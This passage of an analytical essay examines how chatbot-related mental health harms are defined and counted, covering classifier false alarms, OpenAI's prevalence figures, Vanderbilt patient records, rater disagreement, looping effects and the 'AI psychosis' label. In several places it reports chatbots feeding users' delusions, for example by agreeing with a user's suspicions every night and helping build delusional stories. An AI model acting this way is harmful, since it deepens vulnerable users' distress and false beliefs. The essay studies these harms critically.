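| Who agreed | Nine of twelve panel members, drawn from users, clinicians, people with a diagnosis and company staff |
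| Who dissented | Two users in chatbot romances, who found the suggestions insulting, and a clinician who wanted a stricter rule |

The company should also explain what each choice requires of the system. To apply this standard, the system would have to ask users about their friends and keep the answers. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that applying broader definitions of health generally requires more sensitive data than applying biological ones, so a user might prefer a cruder definition that didn't require information about her private life.

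The reason a team writes down may not be its real one. For example, a team could choose a two-hour limit because a competitor had done so, and think of an argument about sleep afterwards. Casacuberta and colleagues think the written reason is still useful, since other people can test the argument about sleep whatever led the team to make it. They don't expect it to persuade every reader, as long as an outsider can see what the team meant by its terms and why it acted as it did.

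The record should include its date and a time for review. Casacuberta and colleagues warn developers to be careful with old data, noting that what many people called disease a few decades ago is now described as neurodiversity or sexual orientation. If a later trial found that people in chatbot romances kept their friends and were happy with the arrangement, the two dissenting users could ask the company to reconsider, and it would have their original objection on file.

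## Turning a definition into a count

The company's rule about relationships now has a purpose, a comparison and a standard, but the company still doesn't know how many users its chatbot harms. It can't look through a million accounts and see lost friendships, so it has to count something it can observe.

### From a concept to a number

To get a number, the company needs *indicators*, observable signs of what it wants to measure, and a *threshold*, the point at which a sign is strong enough to count. Human raters or a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories, must then apply both to each user. To report a rate, the company also needs a *denominator*, the total it divides by.

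Suppose the indicator is how often users mention their friends, and the threshold is a fall by half within six months. Marta used to talk about her card game most weeks and no longer mentions it, so the classifier flags her. The flag doesn't show whether the games ended because of the chatbot or because a neighbour moved away. The classifier would also flag a man who talks about his friends less because he now sees them more. If it flags 2,000 people, the company could publish that as either 0.2 per cent of a million accounts or 2 per cent of the 100,000 people who use the chatbot every week.

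*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea from the social sciences to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Designers of such systems often claim to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and have to infer them from stand-ins such as pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking that a measure covers everything the concept includes, agrees with other measures of the same thing, doesn't pick up something else by accident, and predicts what it should. The company could therefore check whether the users it flags also score as lonelier on a questionnaire, or are merely less talkative.

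Validity differs from *reliability*, which is whether a measure gives consistent results. A company that counted nights with more than two hours of use would get the same answer every time, but it might not be measuring harm.

Wallach and a larger group of colleagues extended this approach to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They distinguish four things: the loose cluster of meanings people attach to a word such as "harm"; the explicit definition a researcher adopts; the instrument that applies the definition, such as a classifier with its instructions; and the measurements the instrument produces. If a researcher goes straight from the loose word to the instrument, the work is hard to criticize because nobody can tell whether a strange result comes from a bad definition or a bad classifier.

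### One corpus, two definitions

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the definition and kept the data the same. They took 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and used a language-model classifier to score each one from 0 to 2 on four scales: how central mental health was to the conversation, how much the user was seeking help, how much clinical language appeared, and how severe any distress was.

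The narrow definition covered only conversations in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, while the broad definition covered any conversation in which mental health came up, even as a side topic.

| Definition | Conversations counted | Share of the corpus | In every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,317 | 0.21% | about 21 |
| Broad | 30,394 | 4.90% | about 490 |

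The broad count is 23 times the narrow one. The broad definition could include a student who wants a summary of a novel about depression, or a woman who complains about her boss and adds that the stress is making her anxious, though neither has asked for help with a psychological problem. A hospital planning a referral service would want the narrow count, while a developer deciding which topics to test a model on might prefer the broad one.

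Neither number measures harm. Leon might not appear in either if he only asks whether his lunch smells of almonds, while a conversation that helped someone through a panic attack would appear in both. The abstract describes a study of how often adolescents discuss mental health with chatbots, but the methods describe no step that separates adolescents from anybody else, so the denominator may include other age groups. *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), epocrates' summary for doctors, points out that the corpus contains only conversations that people chose to make public.

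### The classifier's false alarms

McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against two human reviewers, who read 370 conversations and marked each as related to mental health or not. A third reviewer settled the 22 cases they disagreed on. The classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of related conversations it identified, was 87 per cent. Its *specificity*, the share of unrelated conversations it marked as unrelated, was 95 per cent.

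A specificity of 95 per cent sounds high, but it means that about 5 per cent of unrelated conversations set off a false alarm. In a corpus of 620,699 conversations, most of them unrelated to mental health, that would be roughly 30,000 false alarms. The broad definition picked out 30,394 conversations altogether, so false alarms could account for nearly all of them. We can put the same figures into a standard correction for classifier errors:

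true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result is (0.049 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.87 + 0.95 − 1), or about −0.1 per cent. The share of conversations about mental health in a corpus can't be negative, so the figures in the calculation can't all be right for that corpus.

One possible reason is that the validation figures don't describe the broad definition. The reviewers used a separate yes-or-no label, which the article doesn't equate with either definition. The figures can't describe the narrow definition, which flagged only 0.21 per cent of the corpus. Even if every flag were wrong, its specificity would be about 99.8 per cent.

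The sample is also odd. Working back from the published rates gives roughly these numbers:

| | Reviewers said related | Reviewers said unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 34 | 17 |
| Classifier did not flag | 5 | 314 |

The classifier flagged about 51 of the 370 conversations, or 14 per cent. We would expect the broad definition to flag about 18 in a random sample of the same size from the whole corpus. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference, although the article describes the sample as randomly selected. Either the sample came from a set with a higher share of mental health conversations, or the yes-or-no label was looser than the broad definition.

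If the sample was richer in real cases than the full corpus, a flag in the sample was more likely to be correct, and the published *positive predictive value* of 67 per cent (34 of the 51 flags) is too optimistic for the corpus. If the label was looser, none of the validation figures carry over. The sample is also so small, with 17 false alarms among some 331 unrelated conversations, that the true specificity could easily be 97 per cent. In that case, the flags in the corpus would include around 18,000 false alarms and a good many real cases.

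The published margin of error for the broad count, 4.84 to 4.95 per cent, reflects only chance variation in which conversations the corpus contained. It does not account for misclassification, which is probably a much larger source of error. epocrates is partly right to suggest that the errors weaken the two prevalence figures more than the gap between them. If a third of the broad flags were wrong and every narrow one correct, the gap would shrink from 23-fold to about 15-fold, but if nearly all the broad flags were wrong, little of it would remain. The study does establish that one classifier, applied to one set of conversations, can produce two headline figures that differ by a factor of 23.

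### OpenAI's weekly percentages

False alarms are a bigger problem when the condition is rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's percentage estimates for three kinds of sign. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

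| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

We can't add up the rows, because one person can show several signs. The suicide percentage for users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

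In a footnote, OpenAI describes a trade-off between *precision* (positive predictive value), the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and *recall* (sensitivity), the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. To catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, the company has to accept some false positives. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

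A rate of 0.07 per cent is 7 users in 10,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce about 10 false alarms in the same 10,000, more than the published figure. For most of the 7 to be real cases, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 4 in 10,000. OpenAI doesn't give the classifier's precision or recall, so outsiders can't tell how close it comes to this. Missed cases could also make the published rate too low. The company calls the rates initial estimates that may change materially.

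The choice of precision over recall also depends on values. If a flag only adds a helpline number to the chatbot's reply, a false alarm briefly annoys the user, and it makes sense to flag freely. If a flag sent police to the user's home, the company would need to be much surer. Two companies with identical users and equally good classifiers could publish different rates because they respond to flags differently.

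People have kept multiplying the 2025 percentages by newer user totals. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15 per cent to 900 million users and reported that over 1.35 million people express suicidal plans or intent each week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than a billion. At the same rate, that would be about 1.5 million people, 300,000 more than the original estimate, though no one has measured the rate again.

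Other errors enter when news outlets repeat the figures. Futurism put the number of people confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, twice what the percentage it quoted implies. It also described the 560,000 as people who may be experiencing AI psychosis. But OpenAI was counting users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, both of which existed long before chatbots, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these cases.

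OpenAI's newer work mostly measures how models respond, not how many users are in distress. MentalHealthBench, the test it released in September 2026, has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3 per cent are emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* repeats the warning that the mix of topics doesn't match their real frequency in ChatGPT. Other benchmarks have equally artificial proportions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined the 332 mental health conversations in an older test, HealthBench, and found that 26.8 per cent concerned postpartum depression and 0.9 per cent psychosis. Those percentages don't measure the relative frequency of the two conditions.

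### Patients at Vanderbilt

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started from medical records instead of conversations. They searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, threw out accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups:

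- 28 had "AI psychosis", a disputed term that the study uses for chatbot use that made psychosis worse.
- 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use.
- 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

The headline rate is 28 out of 215,712, or 0.013 per cent, but it depends heavily on which patients we include. The study divided the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. One case fitted no category. Counting only psychosis that a chatbot had started would give three patients, while counting every patient whose psychosis involved AI, through chatbot use or as part of a delusion, would give 56.

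The line between the two groups of 28 also depends on what staff wrote down. If a man believed that ChatGPT was putting thoughts in his head, and nobody noted whether he had ever used it, he would belong to the second group, though the missing note is weak evidence that he hadn't. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young people in the United States, 19.2 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3 per cent of those had told nobody. NPR reports that a 29-year-old woman confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in 2025, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. A study of medical notes would probably have missed what she told the chatbot.

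Other features of the study could push the count up. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the Vanderbilt clinicians searched the records because they had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. A hospital with that experience may have more cases than others, or staff who are quicker to ask. The notes that a chatbot made a patient worse also reflect somebody's judgment about cause, and some of these patients might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design can't establish causation.

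They describe their estimate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. All 28 patients had that diagnosis, but the denominator includes everyone who received mental health care. If 10,000 of those 215,712 people had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the rate among them would be 0.28 per cent, more than 20 times the published rate.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages. The numbers look alike, but comparing them makes little sense because every part of the count differs. If they measured the same thing, signs of psychosis would be about five times as common among ordinary ChatGPT users as AI psychosis is among psychiatric patients.

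| | McBain and colleagues | OpenAI, psychosis or mania | Bergson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A conversation | A user | A patient |
| Indicator | Mental health as a topic, or a request for help | Possible signs of an emergency | A note that chatbot use worsened psychosis |
| Denominator | 620,699 public conversations | Everyone active that week | 215,712 patients in mental health care |
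| Period | Whatever the corpus covers | One week | Over three years |
| Who decides | A language model | The company's detection system | Two raters, with a third for ties |
| Result | 0.21% or 4.90% | 0.07% | 0.013% |

The period over which users are counted can greatly change the rate. If 0.07 per cent of a stable group of users showed signs each week, the yearly rate could be anywhere from 0.07 per cent, if they were the same people every week, to 3.6 per cent, if they were different people each time.

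Figures from one company can be just as hard to compare. Undark (2025) reports that Anthropic classed about 3 per cent of interactions with its chatbot Claude as therapy, counselling, companionship or other "affective conversations". *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that, by the spring of 2026, roughly 6 per cent of Claude conversations involved "personal guidance". The second category covers people who want information and a view on what to do next, presumably including whether to accept a job, so the higher figure does not show that emotional use doubled.

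McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three tiers separately: crises, conversations in which people seek clinical help, and broader emotional or personal conversations. This would stop people from comparing a count of emergencies with a count of chats about a bad day. Each company would still decide how to distinguish a crisis from a bad day.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

When raters disagree about a case, researchers usually try to train them better or average their ratings. Whether this helps depends on why the raters disagree, which is hard to tell from the usual statistics.

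Raw agreement can be misleading even as a measure of consistency. The two reviewers in the study by McBain and colleagues agreed on 94 per cent of conversations, but most conversations are obviously not about mental health, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

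For these reviewers, kappa was 0.65. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared experts' majority ratings of chatbot behaviour with an automated judge's. Raw agreement was only 83.3 per cent, but kappa was slightly higher than the reviewers', at 0.667, because less agreement was expected by chance.

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time. They judged whether a model's response was desirable, not whether a user was in distress, so the figure doesn't validate the company's prevalence rates. OpenAI gives no kappa. Kappa would be between about 0.4 and 0.5 if the clinicians approved of half the responses, and below 0.3 if they approved of only a fifth.

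The psychiatrists in another study agreed even less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, after a 90-minute session in which they practised together using the scales. The reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the lowest acceptable value. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder.

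Some psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Random mistakes by tired raters would have produced differences in both directions. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the user engaged, and the third emphasised the user's culture. Averaging a 1 from the first and a 5 from the second gives a 3, which neither would defend. Three people can't represent a profession, but their ratings show that trained experts with shared instructions may not agree.

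Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies and that averaging can't resolve such differences. They seem right about averaging, but some of the disagreement may be factual. For example, a trial could help to show whether an abrupt referral to a helpline drives suicidal users away. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, notes that patients tend to do worse when therapy ends too early, but that this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. If a trial found that referrals kept people safe without driving them away, the psychiatrist who cared most about engagement might change her ratings even though her values stayed the same.

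If two raters disagree about Leon because one missed the message in which he mentioned losing eight kilos, pointing it out should settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the chatbot made him worse, comparing his messages from before and after he began using it would help, though perhaps not enough. But two raters could read everything Ruth has written in two years, agree about how she sleeps and whom she sees on Sundays, and still disagree about whether her romance is a problem. More training would make their answers match only by teaching one rater to apply the other's standard. It would be more honest to publish both counts, each with the standard used.

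### Signs that a count reflects its threshold

Every count of this kind depends on a threshold, but some depend on it so heavily that they reveal little about users. Several signs should make a reader suspicious:

- A small change in the definition multiplies the count, which suggests that many cases lie near the line.
- The classifier's false-alarm rate is about as large as the rate it is supposed to measure.
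- The count moves when the company revises its instructions. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones for this reason, so a fall in its rates wouldn't by itself show that users were doing better.
- Raters agree about extreme cases such as Leon's but split over those near the line.
- The threshold is a round number with no stated connection to harm. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that less than 2 per cent of teenage users talk to the chatbot for over three hours without stopping. A computer can measure this almost perfectly, but no teenager becomes unwell in the hundred and eighty-first minute.
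- People just above the threshold fare no worse afterwards than people just below it.

We have to follow users to find out how they fare afterwards. Morrin argues that we can't reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two users can write much the same thing in very different states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Morrin proposes asking users to donate their conversations and, with their consent, linking these to later events in their health records, such as hospital admissions and self-harm. If the users a classifier flags later do no worse than similar users it didn't flag, its threshold doesn't mark a risk of those events, even if it sorts people consistently.

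## Checking how a label changes the people it describes

Unlike a bone given a T-score, a user can find out how a company classifies them and change in response. Suppose the company publishes its rule about relationships and sends a notice to everyone it flags. Marta, who gets one in March, might take it seriously and ring her neighbours. She might start mentioning them to the chatbot so that the notices stop, or join an online group of people with similar notices and begin to think of herself as one of them. By the following year, a drop in how often users mention their friends may no longer indicate what it did when the company chose to track it.

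### How the loop works

Hacking calls this feedback the *looping effect*. His main example, in an essay for the London Review of Books, *Making Up People* (2006), is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seem to have several distinct personalities. It developed roughly as follows:

1. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis.
2. Unhappy people started to show the symptoms that psychiatrists expected. Clinics and television talk shows spread the idea.
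3. The symptoms became more elaborate. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17.
4. Psychiatrists added the new symptoms to the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out more personalities. They also taught that the cause was forgotten sexual abuse in childhood, and patients duly recovered memories of it.

The diagnosis was therefore different for the next patients, and the process began again. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) identifies five parts of such a loop: a classification, the people it covers, the institutions that use it, the knowledge they spread, and the experts who produce that knowledge.

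A real condition can still be subject to the looping effect. Hacking thinks it absurd to say that no high-functioning autistic people existed in 1950. But nobody then could think of themselves that way or explain themselves to an employer in those terms, and by 2000 many people did.

A baseline can also move because other people respond to the label. If warnings about chatbots persuade most users to cut down to half an hour a night, Marta's two hours will look far more abnormal than they did last year, even though she hasn't changed how she spends her evenings.

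A rise in recorded cases doesn't show whether the people or the use of the label has changed. The first large survey of autistic children, in the London district of Camberwell, found 4.5 autistic children in every 10,000. By 2006, an American survey put the figure at 57. Hacking reports a debate over whether autism had become more common or doctors had widened the definition and become more alert to it.

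### What remains if natural categories respond too

Hacking used to contrast "human kinds" with natural kinds such as chemical elements, partly because he thought only people interact with their classifications. The philosopher Rachel Cooper and others objected that members of many natural categories also change in response to how they are classified. Doctors classify a bacterium as dangerous and treat it with antibiotics, and resistant strains take over. Breeders decide what a spaniel should look like and breed spaniels to match. In *Hacking and Human Kinds*, Lambert replies that critics such as Cooper focus on classification by scientists, whereas Hacking often means classification by governments. For instance, nineteenth-century officials recorded the motives for suicides, which helped create practices such as the suicide note. This reply broadens Hacking's examples but doesn't show that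 only people change in response to being classified.

Hacking himself dropped the contrast between natural and human kinds. He came to think that natural kinds, and therefore human kinds, are not clear enough for anyone to say whether the two are distinct. In the Space of Reasons (2020), a philosophy blog, goes further and argues that the idea of a looping kind is empty.

A company needs to know only whether its own label will change its own users, which doesn't depend on whether looping kinds exist or whether looping is unique to people. The objection does draw attention to how the change happens. Bacteria respond to the drug whatever doctors call them, while Marta may act differently if the notice calls her "reliant" instead of "a regular user". But she can also change without seeing the label, as bacteria do, if the chatbot becomes less warm towards users whom the classifier flags, so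 keeping the classification secret would not prevent a loop.

### Judges who widen a category

People can also widen a category when the things in it cannot respond to being labelled. David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed participants a long series of dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, that share later fell to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. In further experiments, participants widened their idea of a threatening face or an unethical research proposal as these became rarer.

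The researchers controlled how often each type of dot appeared, so the experiments are good evidence that rarity caused the shift. Reviewers of chatbot conversations could easily make the same mistake. If a safer model produces fewer replies that feed delusions, reviewers may start flagging milder ones, and the improvement won't show in the published rate. But participants judged alone and in short sessions, so the experiments don't show that whole professions widen their concepts over decades. The shift also isn't inevitable. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu et al., 2021) found that participants who were told after each answer whether it was correct became stricter, not more lenient, about what counted as the rare item.

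In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had broadened six concepts in recent decades: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. They had applied these concepts to milder cases and to new kinds of cases. Bullying, for example, had come to include messages sent online. Haslam cited changes in published definitions, which show that the official meanings widened. But he chose these examples to illustrate a trend, so they can't establish how general it is.

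Later tests gave mixed results. Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic Inflation in the DSM*, combined more than a hundred studies in which researchers applied successive editions of the manual to the same patients. Overall, the newer criteria were no looser than the older ones, though the criteria for some disorders widened. This design rules out a change in the patients, but it doesn't measure how loosely doctors apply the criteria in practice. Xiao and colleagues (2023), including Haslam, studied the words that appeared near "anxiety" and "depression" in psychology abstracts and general American texts from 1970 to 2018. They expected these nearby words to become milder, but the words became more severe. That may mean people increasingly discuss both as illnesses, but the study didn't measure how much worry a person needs to feel before calling it anxiety.

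A wider category can also be an improvement. People who began to treat control of a partner's money as domestic abuse had noticed something that the older definition missed. We have to look at the newly included cases to decide whether they belong.

### Awareness and self-diagnosis

In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the *prevalence inflation hypothesis*, the idea that mental health awareness campaigns may contribute to the rise in reported mental health problems. Some people will recognise a disorder they had ignored, which is the purpose of the campaigns. Others will interpret ordinary distress as a disorder and change their behaviour to fit. A student who decides that her nerves before a party are an anxiety disorder may stop going to parties and become more anxious about them. Foulkes and Andrews asked other researchers to test the hypothesis.

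The closest test of their idea is a randomised trial that Dasha Sandra and colleagues published in 2025, with just over 200 young adults who did not have attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Those who attended an ADHD awareness workshop became more inclined to think they had the condition than those who attended one on sleep. The effect was weaker when the workshop also explained that expecting symptoms can make people notice or feel them. Random assignment makes the trial good evidence that information can change how healthy people describe themselves. The researchers followed participants for only a week, so the trial can't show whether the new description later made anyone ill.

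Harvey and colleagues (2023) studied a stronger intervention for longer, comparing Australian pupils who took a course on managing emotions with pupils who had ordinary lessons, about 1,070 in total. The pupils on the course reported more depression and anxiety when it ended, although most of the differences had faded six months later. The course taught skills, not diagnoses, so the study is only indirect evidence about labels. Pupils who have spent weeks discussing their feelings may also report more symptoms without feeling any worse.

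A chatbot company that sends notices about emotional reliance would be running a much larger awareness campaign. If more users then said they were reliant, the company could not tell from that alone whether it had found existing cases or created new ones.

### Gaming disorder

The World Health Organization has already made a disputed label for heavy use of a technology an official diagnosis. The eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) defines *gaming disorder* as a pattern of gaming with three features: impaired control over playing, giving games priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing or playing more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in areas such as family life, education or work. It must normally last at least 12 months, though a doctor can diagnose it sooner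 in severe cases. The definition sets no limit on hours, so someone who plays five hours a day and keeps up with everything else does not qualify.

Espen Aarseth and a large group of researchers urged the World Health Organization to drop its definition of gaming disorder while it was still a draft (*Scholars' Open Debate Paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder Proposal*, 2017). They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drug use and gambling, and that experts didn't agree on the symptoms. They also predicted that the label would feed moral panic about games, lead doctors to diagnose healthy children, stigmatise ordinary players, and encourage researchers to confirm the disorder instead of asking whether it existed.

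Joël Billieux and colleagues (2017) replied in *Functional Impairment Matters in the Screening and Diagnosis of Gaming Disorder* that requiring impairment would keep enthusiastic players out of the category. Other supporters pointed to patients who were already seeking treatment. The reply about impairment is good as far as the written criteria go, but it is less reassuring about how parents and schools use the label. A parent who says "my son has gaming disorder" may mean only that he won't come to dinner. Impairment also partly depends on other people's reactions. If a boy's parents take away his computer and he stops speaking to them, the dispute over gaming has damaged family life, whether or not the gaming itself had.

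The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in ICD-11, which it released in 2018. Member states adopted the classification in 2019, and it came into effect in 2022. England's health service opened a specialist clinic. Estimates of how many people have the disorder still depend heavily on method. In *Global Prevalence of Gaming Disorder*, Stevens and colleagues (2021) combined 53 studies and estimated a prevalence of 3.05 per cent, but only 1.96 per cent when they used the studies with better samples. In 2021, China limited under-18s to three hours of online games a week. Critics of the diagnosis had feared this kind of policy, but China had rules on minors' gaming long before the diagnosis existed.

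It is hard to say who was right about the label's effects. A good test would have asked players the same questions before and after the decision, in places that adopted the diagnosis early and in places that adopted it late. The pandemic would have confused even this comparison, because people had more reason to play games in those years. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, credit the diagnosis with raising awareness of problematic gaming, but Aarseth's group and its opponents both expected more awareness and disagreed about whether it would help players.

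### AI psychosis

Researchers and journalists now apply the label "AI psychosis" to a much more varied set of cases. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) define it as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged interaction with generative AI. They suggest that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" (LLM means large language model) might be more precise, but keep the popular term for simplicity. Under this definition, a woman with an anxiety disorder has AI psychosis if she sleeps worse after a week of late-night conversations with a chatbot, even if she knows that worry is keeping her awake.

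In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that the definition of AI psychosis is too broad, citing worsening anxiety and insomnia as an example. They think psychosis involves estrangement from the world people share and an inability to see how strange one's own view has become. They also object to grouping patients by the topic of their delusions. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatment, and nobody proposes a diagnosis of "neighbour psychosis". Delusions about machines also date back to at least 1810, when a doctor described a patient who believed that an "air loom" was influencing him.

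They are equally worried that ordinary attachment will be called illness, and they want to protect people like Ruth, who sees her friends on Sundays and does her job. We don't call people ill for mourning a character in a film designed to move them, and companies likewise design chatbots to win users' trust and affection. Users who fear being called psychotic may hide a romance with a chatbot from the friends and doctors best placed to notice when something goes wrong. The comparison with films has limits, though, because few film-goers think the character loves them back. Au Yeung and colleagues describe the romantic cases among reported delusions as ones in which the user believes that the AI shares their feelings. That belief is a better boundary than attachment alone, since Ruth can love her chatbot without believing that it loves her.

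Public opinion could change which beliefs about AI count as delusions. ICD-11 doesn't count a belief as a delusion if it is normal in the person's culture. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a poll from July 2026 in which roughly 10 to 20 per cent of American adults thought that AI systems were already conscious. If that share rose to 60 per cent, a user's belief that her chatbot was conscious would be ordinary, and a doctor would have less reason to call it a delusion, though the user might be no better or worse off than before.

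People outside medicine are stretching the term as well. TechRadar's *Do you have 'AI psychosis'?* reports that people told its journalist they suspect it in their bosses, partners and relatives, and that several thought they might have had it themselves. A psychiatrist told her that some people use the term for software developers who are so excited by AI that they go without sleep. This looks like the beginning of the kind of widening that Haslam described, although a few anecdotes are not enough to measure it.

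### Dividing the cases by the chatbot's role

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous propose replacing the single label with four roles that a chatbot can have in psychosis. Torous, a psychiatrist, explains them in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*:

| Role | What the chatbot does | Example or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis | Very hard to prove |
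| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in a fake romance |
| Co-author | Helps to build a story that encourages risky acts | A young man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen |
| Object | Becomes the focus of a delusion | A patient developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers |

These roles can lead to different decisions. Torous expects the patient in the last row to continue developing schizophrenia even without the chatbot, whereas removing it might help the patient who stays up all night. He had expected a wave of patients with AI psychosis but did not see one, although the clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed a rise. He considers the catalyst role very rare.

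Even with a detailed medical history, it is hard to establish that a chatbot acted as a catalyst. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with new psychosis after chatbot use. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reports that the patient stopped taking antipsychotic medication and relapsed on returning to the chatbot. The relapse suggests that the chatbot played a part, but stopping the medication could also have caused it.

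Some people also don't clearly fit any one role. Leon's fears may have started before he used the chatbot, so it wasn't clearly a catalyst. Torous describes amplification in patients with a documented history, but no doctor had yet seen Leon. The chatbot agreed with his suspicions every night, which sounds like co-authorship, but it didn't urge him to do anything. It would be more informative for a clinician to record more than one role, or "uncertain", than to force Leon into one category.

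Augustin and colleagues instead prefer a narrower term, "AI-associated delusions", meaning persistent false beliefs that a person and an AI build together through sustained interaction. This excludes the anxious woman, Ruth, and a patient who has delusions about a chatbot he has never used.

### Whether to make it a separate diagnosis

In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung and colleagues weigh the case for a distinct diagnosis. Supporters can argue that the reported cases look unusual. Patients mainly have delusions, and rarely the hallucinations or disordered speech that doctors often see in psychosis. Many withdraw from people while talking intensely to the AI, so they seem to have redirected their sociability rather than lost it. The AI can also help patients work out the details of their delusions, which the radios in earlier patients' delusions could not do.

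One argument against the label "AI psychosis" is that doctors already have diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, and can record AI use as one contributing factor. Nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Journalists and doctors are more likely to report dramatic cases than to report on the many heavy users who come to no apparent harm. A label centred on psychosis could also distract from other problems, such as a chatbot that gives endless reassurance to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Au Yeung and colleagues also mention looping, and add that people may learn the label from a chatbot. Someone could ask a chatbot whether she has AI psychosis, get a list of signs, and begin to notice them in herself.

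The arguments against a separate diagnosis seem stronger for now. Descriptions of the unusual pattern come mainly from news stories and case reports, and Au Yeung and colleagues say their own summary of it should not serve as diagnostic criteria. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented cases. A diagnosis based on the first reported cases could also confirm itself, because doctors would look for the features in the criteria and miss patients who lacked them.

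### Reasons to keep a provisional label

Without a shared term, doctors and regulators would struggle to find the cases they need to study. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such experiences to agree on a working definition. They also want case registries and a reporting channel like those for drug side effects, and they think recognition could help patients whose doctors or insurers don't take the problem seriously. A psychologist quoted by TechRadar calls the term a good starting point but says she would not put it in a clinical record.

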